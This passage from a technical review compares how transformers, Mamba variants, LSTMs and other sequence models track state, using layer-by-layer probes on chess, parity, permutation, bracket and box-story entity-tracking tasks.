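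The update rule accounts for only part of the gain. The block version of SLiCE has more parameters than the diagonal one, but size can't be the whole reason, because the 18.6-million-parameter block model scores 94.4% and the 27.2-million-parameter diagonal model scores 91.3%. Besides its rotations, Mamba-3 differs from Mamba-2 in that its update also takes in the previous token's input, and the version used here writes four vectors into memory at each step instead of one. Any of these differences could produce the gain. Lahoti and colleagues tested the rotations separately, but on synthetic tasks. On parity, where guessing scores about 0, Mamba-3 scored 100 and the same model without its input-dependent rotations scored 2.

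Diagonal SLiCE also became numerically unstable on some full-length random games, where its training loss measure became extremely large, averaging 4 × 10¹⁷ at 8 million parameters. Unlike Mamba's update, SLiCE's does not force the factors below 1. Over hundreds of plies, a product of factors slightly above 1 can explode, just as a product of factors below 1 shrinks toward zero.

Gated DeltaNet gives the cleanest test because its two versions have the same number of parameters. The benefit of swapping disappears at the largest size, where the two versions score 61.19% and 61.17% on full-length random games. Both may lose count of the moves, which would hide any difference in how well they track the pieces, but this can't be confirmed because the breakdown by label type covers only the main version. Training may also have failed to find the register-swapping solution described earlier. With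 one layer, where that solution would help most, swapping adds only two points on human games (49.5% against 47.5%). The solution may not fit in the model, because each head uses addresses of 48 numbers, which allows only 48 fully separate registers where a board needs 64, and a layer can't swap registers in different heads.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports a similar surprise. Its tasks range from variables that a program sets once, to variables that it overwrites or updates from their own old value, to variables that it copies from one another. Chess in this notation belongs with the copying tasks, since a move copies the contents of one square to another. Recurrent models without negative factors succeeded on tasks where variables depend on their own old value, which the theory had seemed to rule out. Rounding explains this, because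 the impossibility proof by Grazzi and colleagues assumes exact multiplication, while a restricted Gated DeltaNet can use rounding errors to compute parity at any length. So a theoretical limit on an update rule may be less strict on real hardware.

On permutations of five objects, a richer update rule makes a clear difference. Walker and colleagues counted how many layers each model needed to pass 90% accuracy. Block-diagonal SLiCE and an LSTM each needed only one layer at every sequence length from 3 to 20, whereas Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Chess games of normal length contain few sequences that are this hard to track, which may be why extra depth makes up for most of a simple rule's weakness in chess.

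Mamba-2 is the most useful of these variants for comparing state-space models with transformers, because its update is closer to the original Mamba's than Mamba-3's is. At 8 million parameters, it scores 68.4% on random games of human length, against the transformer's 39.1%. At 40 million, it trails slightly, with 95.8% to the transformer's 97.4%, and on full-length random games it trails by much more, with 50.0% to 72.9%. Walker and Lyons did not include the original Mamba, which HaileyStormC used and which can erase its memory more selectively than Mamba-2.

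## Parity, permutations and brackets: five architectures probed layer by layer

Jiang put the same probe after every layer of a transformer, a Mamba and an LSTM trained on the same data, which neither the Othello nor the chess experiments did. The three tasks are artificial, with between 2 and 11 possible states. They are small enough that Jiang could train every model four times from different random seeds, which shows how much of a layer profile comes from the architecture and how much from random variation in training.

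### Three tasks with a known state

The first task is parity, where the correct output at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 otherwise. For example, the input 0 1 1 1 0 gives 0 1 0 1 1. This is hard for Mamba because, as explained earlier, its update cannot flip a sign.

In the permutation task, the model tracks three objects in a row and reports which of the six possible arrangements they are in. Each token is an instruction, either "swap the first two" or "rotate all three", which moves the first object to the end. Starting from ABC, a swap followed by a rotation gives BAC and then ACB, while a rotation followed by a swap gives BCA and then CBA. The order of the tokens therefore matters, unlike in parity.

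In the bracket task, the model reads a string of round and square brackets and reports after each one how many are still open. For ( [ ] ( the answers are 1, 2, 1, 2. Jiang capped the depth at 10, which leaves 11 possible answers, and made every string close all its brackets by the end. A model can find the answers by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one, whether round or square. It doesn't need a stack, a list in which only the latest item is accessible, although Jiang describes the task as tracking one.

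### The layer profiles

All five models have four layers and a width of 128. The transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 have about 830,000 parameters each, the LSTM about 530,000 and the GRU about 398,000. Jiang gave the LSTM and the GRU residual connections, so they too have a residual stream to probe. Each model trained on 50,000 sequences of 40 tokens, with the correct state as the target at every token.

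The tasks have different numbers of possible answers, so Jiang rescales each probe's accuracy as Garg does, but with chance accuracy as the floor (1/2 for parity, 1/6 for permutations and 1/11 for brackets). The table shows averages over four seeds.

| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
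| Parity | Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Parity | GRU | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Permutations | GRU | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
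| Brackets | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | Mamba-2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | GRU | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first version of the paper, titled *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang interpreted these profiles as a reversal between tasks. On parity and permutations, the recurrent models concentrate the state in a late layer, while the transformer builds it up gradually. On brackets, the recurrent models build up the state across layers, while the transformer already encodes it in the early layers.

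The evidence for the first half is weak. On parity, the transformer's lead at the third layer averages over seeds that scored from 0.27 to 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.29. In one transformer the state appeared late, much like in a recurrent model. On permutations, Mamba is ahead of the transformer at the third layer and Mamba-2 is about level with it. For every architecture on both tasks, the probe first gets within half a point of its best score at the last layer.

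The GRU's runs differed even more from one another. On parity, its average of 0.43 at the first layer comes from one seed that scored 1.0 and three that scored between 0.21 and 0.25. At the third layer, the average of 0.82 and standard deviation of 0.36 are consistent with three seeds at 1.0 and one at about 0.28. A single GRU layer can compute parity, and the loss depends only on the last layer's output, so the loss is the same whichever layer computes it. The LSTM also needs only one layer, but it consistently used the last.

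"Concentrated late" also describes the LSTM better than Mamba. If a probe recovers the state exactly at some positions and does no better than chance at the others, the rescaled score equals the share of positions it recovers. On 40-token sequences, Mamba's parity scores correspond to about 4, 8, 18 and 40 tokens after its four layers, so the count roughly doubles with each layer. On permutations the counts are 7, 12, 22 and 40. The LSTM's are 4, 6, 8 and 40. On a linear scale both curves seem to jump at the end, but Mamba's is closer to the exponential rise that Li and colleagues found in transformers trained on permutations. This reading assumes that the positions each layer gets right are the early ones. Measuring accuracy at each position would test this.

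The transformer on permutations reaches about 7, 11, 18 and 37 tokens by the same calculation. Strict doubling from single tokens would cover only 16 tokens after four layers, so these transformers must combine more than two stretches at a time or use some other shortcut.

The second half of the reversal, on brackets, is better supported, although it covers only one layer. After the first layer, the transformer scores 0.99 (standard deviation 0.004), Mamba 0.81 (0.09) and the LSTM 0.73 (0.07). The GRU scores 0.94, closer to the transformer than to the LSTM, so whether a model uses attention or recurrence doesn't determine the order even here. By the second layer, all five models are at the ceiling.

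A transformer can compute bracket depth in one layer because the depth is a sum. Suppose the model codes an opening bracket as +1 and a closing one as −1, and an attention head attends evenly to all tokens so far. At token 20, after 12 opening and 8 closing brackets, the head outputs the average, 0.2. The model also encodes the position, and 0.2 × 20 = 4 is the depth. Jiang found this kind of pattern in the transformer's first layer, where all four heads spread their attention almost evenly, with a slight preference for recent tokens, and none specialised in open brackets. A count of ones doesn't help in the same way with parity, because parity alternates as the count rises, so a linear probe cannot read it off the count.

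Mamba can also add up +1s and −1s by keeping its decay factor a close to 1. But with a = 0.99, a bracket from 40 tokens ago would count only 67% as much as a recent one, which makes neighbouring depths harder to tell apart. A second possible reason for Mamba's slower start is that each transformer layer has two steps, attention and then a feed-forward network, while a Mamba layer has only one. If two Mamba layers count as one transformer layer, as Vafa and colleagues assumed for Othello, the difference on brackets disappears.

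### Checks on the probes

To check that the probes had not learned the answers themselves, Jiang trained control probes on shuffled labels, giving each sequence all the answers from another sequence. A control probe can still learn which answers are common at each position, but nothing about the particular sequence. Control accuracy was 50% on parity, 18% on permutations and 24% on brackets at every layer, while the real probes reached between 94% and 100% at their best layers.

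The 24% on brackets is well above the 9% expected from random guessing because strings start and end at depth zero, which makes some depths much more likely at some positions. A probe given only the position would score about 0.17 in the table rather than 0. This doesn't affect the order of the models, but the bracket scores have a higher baseline than those for the other two tasks.

Jiang also compared the linear probe with a small two-layer network. The network added at most 0.75 points at the layers where the state first becomes fully readable, but about 6 points at Mamba's first layer on brackets, so that layer already has some depth information that a linear probe misses.

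All these probes read the residual stream. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares the residual stream with the recurrent memory in pretrained Mamba language models. Its prompts require an intermediate concept that never appears in the text. To complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", for example, a model can use "Seattle" on the way to "Canada". The paper measures how well each kind of vector reveals such concepts from the vector's average effect on the model's final output, without a trained probe.

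In a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the concepts could be read better from the memory than from the stream on all six types of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the memory scored 0.80 on order of operations, against 0.46 for the stream, and 0.71 on correcting typos, against 0.30. In all four Mamba models that Wang and Reid tested, reading both together beat reading the stream alone on at least five of the six types. A concept in a language model differs from a running parity bit, and Wang and Reid used no matched transformer to show what the difference means for the comparison. Still, Jiang's low scores at Mamba's early layers could understate what those layers hold in memory.

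### Sequences three times as long

Jiang tested the models trained at length 40 on sequences of up to 120 tokens. The table gives the percentage of tokens at which the model's own output was right on the 120-token sequences.

| Task | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 77.3 | 66.6 | 50.0 |
| Permutations | 100.0 | 48.2 | 42.1 | 16.7 |
| Brackets | 61.6 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 9.1 |

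The GRU also got 100% on parity and permutations, and on brackets it beat Mamba by more than 21 points with half as many parameters. Mamba-2 came between the transformer and the recurrent networks on all three tasks.

The transformer's parity score is almost exactly what a model would get if it were right on the first 40 tokens and guessed on the other 80, which is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 66.7%. The same calculation works for permutations, where guessing is right 16.7% of the time. The last-layer probe was right about 93% of the time at length 40, so the predicted score is 1/3 × 93% + 2/3 × 16.7%, or about 42%, and the measured score was 42.1%. The transformer therefore seems to have learned nothing on these two tasks that carries over past the training length.

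One possible cause is that the transformer learns a separate vector for each position, and training never updated the vectors for positions after 40. But Jiang tried two position encodings that extend to any length, ALiBi and RoPE, and they helped only marginally. Adding GRU-style gates to the transformer didn't change the ranking either.

Mamba does better than this. Its 77.3% on parity is what a model would score if it were right on the first 65 tokens and guessed afterwards, and its 48.2% on permutations corresponds to being right on about the first 45. A gradual decline could produce the same averages. Jiang also trained Mamba without the short convolution that lets it see the last few inputs directly. At length 120, removing the convolution lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on permutations and 6.8 on parity, and made no significant difference on brackets.

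*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* reports a similar ranking on parity with larger models. When trained with the correct answer as a target at every token, a one-layer LSTM was perfect at twice the training length, while a six-layer transformer did no better than chance. To learn parity on strings of up to 30 digits, the LSTM needed 2 example sequences and the transformer about 11,700. Mamba, which the paper tested on addition modulo 5, shared slightly more of what it learned between lengths than the transformer did but far less than the LSTM, which fits its middle position in Jiang's results.

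On brackets even the LSTM falls to 62%, although a counter should work at any length. The training data may be part of the reason. A balanced string of 40 brackets spends less time near depth 10 than one of 120, so deep answers are rarer in training than in the test. Jiang varied the number of bracket types from two to four, and Mamba's lead over the transformer stayed at about 15 points, as expected if all the models are only counting.

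### Changing only what the model has to predict

A model can count brackets without storing whether they are round or square. Jiang tested whether the models store the type anyway. One group of models learned to predict the depth, as before, and another learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket from the same strings. Jiang then probed both groups for the type.

The test uses only positions where a closing bracket uncovers one that opened at least eight tokens earlier, so the model must have retained its type. Simple shortcuts still work at some of these positions. If a string has one unmatched round bracket and no unmatched square ones, counting each kind is enough to identify the open bracket, and a probe that had only these counts got 75% right. Jiang therefore built a set of matched strings with the same counts and the same last four tokens but different answers. For instance,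 strings that still have ( [ and [ ( open can have identical counts but different innermost open brackets. On this set the shortcuts score exactly 50%. The table gives the probe's accuracy in reading the type, in percent.

| Trained to predict | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Transformer | 53.0 | 72.8 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Type | Mamba | 57.3 | 63.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
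| Depth | Transformer | 49.8 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Depth | Mamba | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |

Probes recovered almost nothing about the bracket type from any layer of the depth models. Jiang repeated the test with models that predicted depth in only two classes, to match the two bracket types, and probe accuracy still stayed between 50% and 57%. A nonlinear probe did no better. So these models kept a count of the open brackets but not a list of them, at least in the residual stream. High accuracy on bracket depth is therefore not evidence that a model tracks a stack.

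The third layer gives the fairest comparison of the models that report bracket type, because the fourth feeds the output directly. The transformer scores 96% there and Mamba 80%, with standard deviations of about 6 and 4 points. In both models, type becomes readable much later than depth did. So even on identical strings, the number of layers a state takes to become readable depends heavily on which part of it the model has to report.

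A model trained to predict one target can retain other information. In a related test, Jiang grouped four bracket types into two classes and trained models to predict only the class. Probes could still read the exact type up to 59% of the time in the transformer and 51% in Mamba, compared with 25% for guessing. Jiang had predicted no more than 30%.

Jiang fixed the criteria for this test and several others before training the models, and most of the predictions failed. The most important predictions came from dividing tasks into those where each token updates a single running state and those that involve a stack. Jiang used this division to predict how early three new states would become readable, and counted a prediction as correct only if it held for both the transformer and Mamba. All three failed, two of them narrowly. The theory predicted that the third state, the carry digit in base-4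 addition, would become readable late, but it was readable almost immediately. A probe that saw only the current column got the carry right 88% of the time, so the task was easy at a single token. Jiang has since dropped the theory.

For Mamba, there is better evidence that parity-like tasks and bracket types differ. Jiang compared them with the same number of possible answers, using only models with at least 99% accuracy. On a scale where 1 means readable from the first layer, the parity-like tasks scored between 0.24 and 0.33 and the bracket types between 0.69 and 0.72. With the same training budget, the transformers didn't learn the parity-like tasks well enough for this comparison.

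### Pretrained models and real code

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models of similar size on the same tasks, Mamba-130M with 24 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. On parity, the state becomes readable late in Mamba and steadily more readable through Pythia's layers. On brackets, it is readable within Pythia's first few layers and becomes readable gradually in Mamba. At the last layer, probes on both models were 97% to 99% accurate on parity and brackets. The layer-by-layer results for permutations are harder to interpret, because the probes were only 63% accurate on Pythia and 79% on Mamba.

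To see whether the bracket result holds outside artificial strings, Jiang took Python functions from a public collection and labelled every token with the number of brackets open at that point. Most Python tokens sit at shallow bracket depths, so both models already did well at the lowest layer (86% for Pythia, 82% for Mamba), and we can learn little from their final accuracies. The layer at which each model nears its best score is more informative. Pythia came within one point of its best 55% of the way up the network, and Mamba 83% of the way. The gap is even larger when counted in layers, because Mamba-130M has twice as many, and it remains if one counts two Mamba layers as one transformer layer.

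The pattern also appears in larger models without any fine-tuning. Jiang probed Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B on bracket strings written in ordinary text. The depth probe scored highest at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia (73%) and at layer 24 of 49 in Mamba (76%). Parity and permutations stayed near chance in both. Tracking brackets helps a model predict text and code, but tracking parity hardly ever does.

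The split between type and depth training did not hold at this size. When Jiang compared a Pythia model and a Mamba model at matched task accuracy, the probes read the bracket type with 84% to 87% accuracy in both. Jiang had first found the Pythia model near chance and the Mamba model at 81%, but the two had learned the task to different degrees. The information probably came from pretraining, since probes already reached 84% to 86% on the models before task training. Jiang also erased probe directions to test whether the models use the information the probes find.

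### Labels at every token

Like the chess models of Walker and Lyons, the models in the layer profiles had to output the state after every token, so the transformer could not defer the computation. The profiles show how many layers each architecture takes to compute a state, and the tests at 120 tokens show whether its method still works at that length.

The models that learned bracket types are a partial exception, because they had targets only at positions where a closing bracket uncovers an old bracket. But Jiang probed them at those same positions, so the tokens in between remain unexamined. In a follow-up, Jiang kept a random 2% to 100% of the possible targets. The transformer's probe accuracy at the second layer stayed between 96% and 98.8%, while Mamba's at the third layer rose from 67% to 84%. Even with 2% of the targets, the transformer scored well above the 73% it had reached with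 targets only at the special positions. Jiang concludes that which tokens have targets matters more than how many do, but reached this explanation after seeing the results.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* removes the intermediate targets, so the model has to output only the final parity. An LSTM learned this from 54 strings of up to 30 digits. The transformer needed 549 strings of up to 10 digits, and did not learn the task with strings of up to 20. The paper measures accuracy and the amount of data each model needs, so it doesn't show what the successful transformers had computed by the middle of a ten-digit string.

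## Objects and their locations in text: stored as the story unfolds or worked out at the question

A network that predicts Othello moves needs the board at every turn, and the chess models that Walker and Lyons trained had to output the position after every move. Predicting ordinary text doesn't require the full state at every step. After "Put the watch into Box 1.", the next word depends very little on what the other boxes hold, and most stories end without a question about them. A few tokens do depend on part of the state. In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", a model can predict the 0 only if it has kept track of the apple, but it doesn't need to know where the other objects are.

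A transformer can therefore wait until a question is asked to work out the state. Training can still reward it for preparing information early, as the myopic version of OthelloGPT suggested, but only if later tokens use that information often enough.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023) built the box-story test in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Each story describes seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each, then gives up to 12 operations and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. In their short example, Box 1 contains the book, Box 2 the apple and Box 4 the brain, and three operations follow.

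| After this sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | book | apple | brain | empty |
| Move the book into Box 2 | empty | apple, book | brain | empty |
| Put the bell into Box 4 | empty | apple, book | brain, bell | empty |
| Move the bell and the brain into Box 5 | empty | apple, book | empty | bell, brain |

The story then ends with "Box 2 contains", and the right answer is the apple and the book. A model that tracks the state as it reads would go through the table row by row, but it needs only the Box 2 column to answer, and one operation changed that column. Kim and Schuster ask about every box after every operation, for a total of 91 questions per story. They accept an answer only if it names exactly the right objects.

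Kim and Schuster designed the task after finding a flaw in earlier evidence. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas had trained probes on T5 and BART, two transformers, to read the contents of seven beakers after each instruction in a text. The probes got 75% to 76% of the beakers right. But 62.7% of the beakers still had their original contents, and 24.9% had been emptied, which a word like "drain" reveals. Kim and Schuster found that the probes were right on 86.8% of these easy cases and 3.1% of the rest. The 2021 study also compared probes on an entity's first and last mentions, but T5 and BART encode a description in both directions, so an early token can carry information from later sentences. Their results can't show when a left-to-right model works out the state.

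The basic box task still allows one shortcut. Every operation names the objects it affects, so the last phrase that mentions an object determines its location. To list the contents of Box 2, a model can find each object's last mention and keep the objects that this mention puts in Box 2. It does not have to combine the operations in order, so the depth bound that Fagnou and colleagues proved for chains of moves does not apply.

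Kim and Schuster also wrote a version that blocks the shortcut by including operations such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3", which can move an object without mentioning it. They fine-tuned T5 on both versions. It was nearly perfect on the basic version and slightly worse on the harder one, where almost all its mistakes were on questions that depended on such a move.

### What probes find at the question and before it

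Tang and colleagues used the version with named objects, reworded so that the objects come before the box number in every phrase. They trained global probes, which predict which box each object is in, and local probes, which predict whether each object is in the box in question, on two transformers, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

At the final "the" of "Box 1 contains the", the global probes on CodeLlama got fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects right, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes got nearly 90%. A third set of probes, which predicted only whether an object had appeared anywhere in the story, also did well. So the vector at this token seems to contain a list of the objects in the story, but to identify the contents of only the box in question. The results for Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

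The 90% accuracy is only slightly above the roughly 85% that a probe would get by always answering "absent", since each object is in at most one of the seven boxes. The local probes' recall and precision are better evidence. They found 63% of the objects that were in a box, and 57% of the objects they placed in a box were actually there.

A transformer might still track state as it reads, by storing each box's new contents at the phrase that changes them and retrieving the latest contents when the question comes. To test this, Tang and colleagues put local probes on the box number in every operation. At the 1 in "Put the watch in Box 1", for example, the probes should find Box 1's new contents, the peach and the watch. The table compares these local probes with probes at the question. Every row except the second uses CodeLlama.

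| Token probed | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in an operation (Llama-3.1-70B) | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy is almost the same at the first and last tokens, but precision is more than four times as high at the last. The contents of a box therefore become readable only at the last token, one or two words after the question names the box.

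One weakness of the probes at the earlier tokens, though, is that Tang and colleagues trained them only on the last layer, because the probes at "the" worked best near the top. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below, so no later token can read the last layer's output at an earlier token. If the model stored a box's contents for later use, it would have to store them in a lower layer.

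Another of their experiments partly fills this gap. They trained a probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs to classify the pair as "never there", "there now" or "removed". For the pair in the current phrase, these probes did well at the box number from about layer 5. When the labels covered every pair mentioned so far, accuracy was close to chance (33%). So the model records each event where it happens but doesn't seem to combine the events into a running record.

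A transformer could also replay the story at the final token, with each layer applying one more operation. In that case, a probe for the box's earlier contents should peak at lower layers than a probe for its final contents. Tang and colleagues found that both probes peaked at about the same layers. By contrast, the models that Li and colleagues trained on permutations combined more steps at each layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the named objects, an explanation that fits the last-mention shortcut.

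Some behavioural tests are also evidence against a running record, at least in the smaller model. In one test, someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0. CodeLlama left out the peach in 62% of these stories, and Llama-3.1-70B in only 1%. In another, the hat is in Box 3 and the story includes the instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0". A model with a record of the boxes could ignore this instruction, but CodeLlama dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of stories and Llama in 49%. The last-mention shortcut would cause the second mistake but not the first, so CodeLlama apparently doesn't reliably use even the order of the mentions.

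### Accuracy and the number of changes

Tang and colleagues ran all these probes without example stories in the prompt, and both models answer badly in that setting. The next table shows the percentage of boxes whose contents each model listed exactly right, rounded to whole numbers and grouped by how many operations had affected the box.

| Model | Example stories in prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
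|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | none | 5 | 23 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-13B | two | 16 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | none | 29 | 56 | 27 | 43 | 30 | 50 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | two | 91 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 69 | 67 | 57 |

With two example stories, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy falls from 91% after one change to 57% after seven. Without them, its accuracy seems to be higher after even numbers of changes than after odd ones, probably because of how many objects are in the box. Most boxes start with one object, and an operation usually adds or removes one, so an odd number of changes tends to leave the box with none or two. Tang and colleagues report that many of CodeLlama's errors were on empty boxes, where the model failed to answer "nothing".

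Two example stories more than triple Llama's accuracy after one change. This matters for the probes because a model that answers incorrectly may not be tracking the boxes at all, and nobody has run the global probes in the setting where Llama gets 91% right. Tang and colleagues also found signs that example stories change how some models process a removal.

An overall average can be misleading, as results from older models show. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, found that Llama 7B was right 97.9% of the time about boxes that no operation had touched and 4.3% of the time about the others. Further training on a lot of code helped several models, perhaps because code depends on the current values of variables. The best model they tested, an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, was right 64.9% of the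 time about boxes that an operation had touched.

Models do much better when the question is worded differently. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short, natural-sounding stories in which objects move between places, and asked where one object ended up. They counted a model as right if it gave the correct ending a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia family of transformers rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and people choosing between endings scored 79.3%. People and the smaller models became less accurate as the stories involved more objects, places and moves, while Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) stayed near 100%.

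Finding one object requires searching for its last mention. Listing a box's contents requires the same search for every object in the story, so part of the performance gap between the two tasks may come from the form of the question rather than from how well the model tracks objects.

### Where seven architectures link a key to its value

All the models in these text experiments are transformers. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares architectures on a simpler task, associative recall. The model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and has to answer with that key's value, here 3. A box story without operations has the same form, with box numbers as keys and objects as values.

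Arora and colleagues trained small two-layer models from scratch on the same 100,032 examples, each with 32 pairs. The models only had to predict the answer at the end, so no training target required them to link a key to its value earlier. To find where each model forms the link, they ran it on a text with the relevant key changed (say, from C to another letter), which removes the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original vector at a single token, between the two layers. If this brings back the right answer, the link passes through that token. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for models of width 256.

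| Model | Original text | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and Hyena uses long convolutions. The other two models, H3 and BaseConv, stayed below 9%, and there was hardly any link to find in them.

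The transformer links C to its value when the value arrives. At the token 3, the lower layer attends to the token before it and copies C into the vector for 3. When C appears again at the end, the upper layer attends to the token marked with C and copies its value. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, the vectors between the layers show no link until the question. People usually expect the opposite, that a recurrent model keeps everything up to date and a transformer works out the answer at the question.

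But these are residual-stream vectors, and Mamba could be holding the link in its recurrent memory, where this test can't detect it. Arora and colleagues checked by restoring vectors inside Mamba's layers, after the short convolution that mixes in the last few inputs. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, restoring the lower layer's vector at the next key, the token right after the value, recovered the answer. The tenth made the link at the value, in the upper layer.

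Mamba brings key and value together one token after the value arrives. Only the recurrent memory can then carry the pair to the end of the text, because the convolution covers just four tokens. The transformer and Mamba both form the link early but store it in different places. A probe on the residual stream would detect it at the value in a transformer, but not until the question in Mamba. Arora and colleagues did not run the same check on DeltaNet or Hyena, so the reverse might hold for those two.

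Mamba depends on the convolution for this task. It learned the task when the convolution's window was at least two tokens wide, but failed with a window of one, which contains no earlier token. It also needs fewer layers than a transformer. A one-layer Mamba got 96% of answers right and a two-layer Mamba got 91%, whereas a one-layer transformer could not learn the task.

Pairs of neighbouring tokens are an easy case for a short convolution. Arora and colleagues therefore used an artificial grammar to build a harder task, in which the two linked symbols can be several tokens apart, like "John" and "chicken" in "John had some chicken". Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. Without its convolution, it still scored 93.4% at width 256, and in that version restoring the value token brought back the answer, as it does in a transformer. Whether a model uses recurrence or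 attention therefore doesn't determine where it stores a link.

Neither task has operations that change a link. The closest these experiments come to a moved object is in the grammar task, where a question about a repeated symbol refers to its latest occurrence.

Arora and colleagues' transformers store links early, and Tang and colleagues' transformers don't store the contents of boxes. These findings are compatible because the two tasks differ. Linking "watch" to "Box 1" uses one phrase, and both sets of models make the link at that phrase. Working out what is in Box 1 means combining several phrases, which the language models seem to leave until the question.

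### Distance from the last mention

An event might be harder to recall simply because it is old. If a model uses the last-mention shortcut, the relevant distance is the number of tokens since the object's last mention. Nearly all the box results are instead reported by number of operations, and stories with more operations are also longer.

Drożdż and Heilbron separated the effects of complexity and object position on human readers' accuracy. In the longer stories, they varied which object the question was about, sometimes choosing one from early in the story. At a given level of complexity, the object's position had no significant effect on accuracy, but each step up in complexity cut the odds of a right answer by about 41%.

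Tang and colleagues tested their probes for "there now" and "removed" at each phrase of the story. At the box number, accuracy fell steadily the later the phrase came, while at the object's name it stayed about level. The decline can't be due to forgetting or distance from the event, because the probes read the model at the moment of the event.

*A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, by Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), varied the total length of the text given to models that were all trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. The two kinds of task were finding the value that belongs to a key in a long list and finding the document that answers a question. Hoang and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token. The table gives the accuracy at the last layer, in percent, averaged over both tasks.

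| Model | 300 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (transformer) | 95.9 | 72.3 | 60.9 | – |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B (transformer) | 88.7 | 70.7 | 53.1 | – |
| Mamba-2.8B | 93.0 | 62.5 | 41.7 | 36.7 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 86.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 | 29.7 |

Mamba trails Pythia by 3 points at 300 tokens and by 19 at 2,000. A fading memory would produce a growing gap like this. Accuracy in all four models peaks at a lower layer, and using the best layer adds 14 to 25 points at 2,000 tokens but leaves both transformers ahead.

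However, longer texts contain more keys and documents to choose from, which makes the task harder however far back the answer is, and the transformers lose a lot of accuracy too. The averages don't separate answers near the start from answers near the end. A cleaner test would fix the story's length and the number of operations, and vary only how long ago the object was last mentioned.

### The missing comparison

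A literature search found no study that trains Mamba, an LSTM and a transformer on the same entity stories and probes every token. Tang and colleagues have the closest probing method, but they used only transformers. Arora and colleagues trained seven architectures on the same data, but they didn't include an LSTM or any operations that change anything. Hoang and colleagues compared models pretrained on the same text, but only at the last token.

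This experiment should suit Mamba when the objects are named, because it could keep one register per object and overwrite it whenever a phrase names that object. Tracking the contents of one box when they are moved to another would be much harder. Training from scratch may be a problem, since Kim and Schuster's T5 answered almost every question with "empty" when trained from random weights, while the pretrained T5 learned the same task nearly perfectly.

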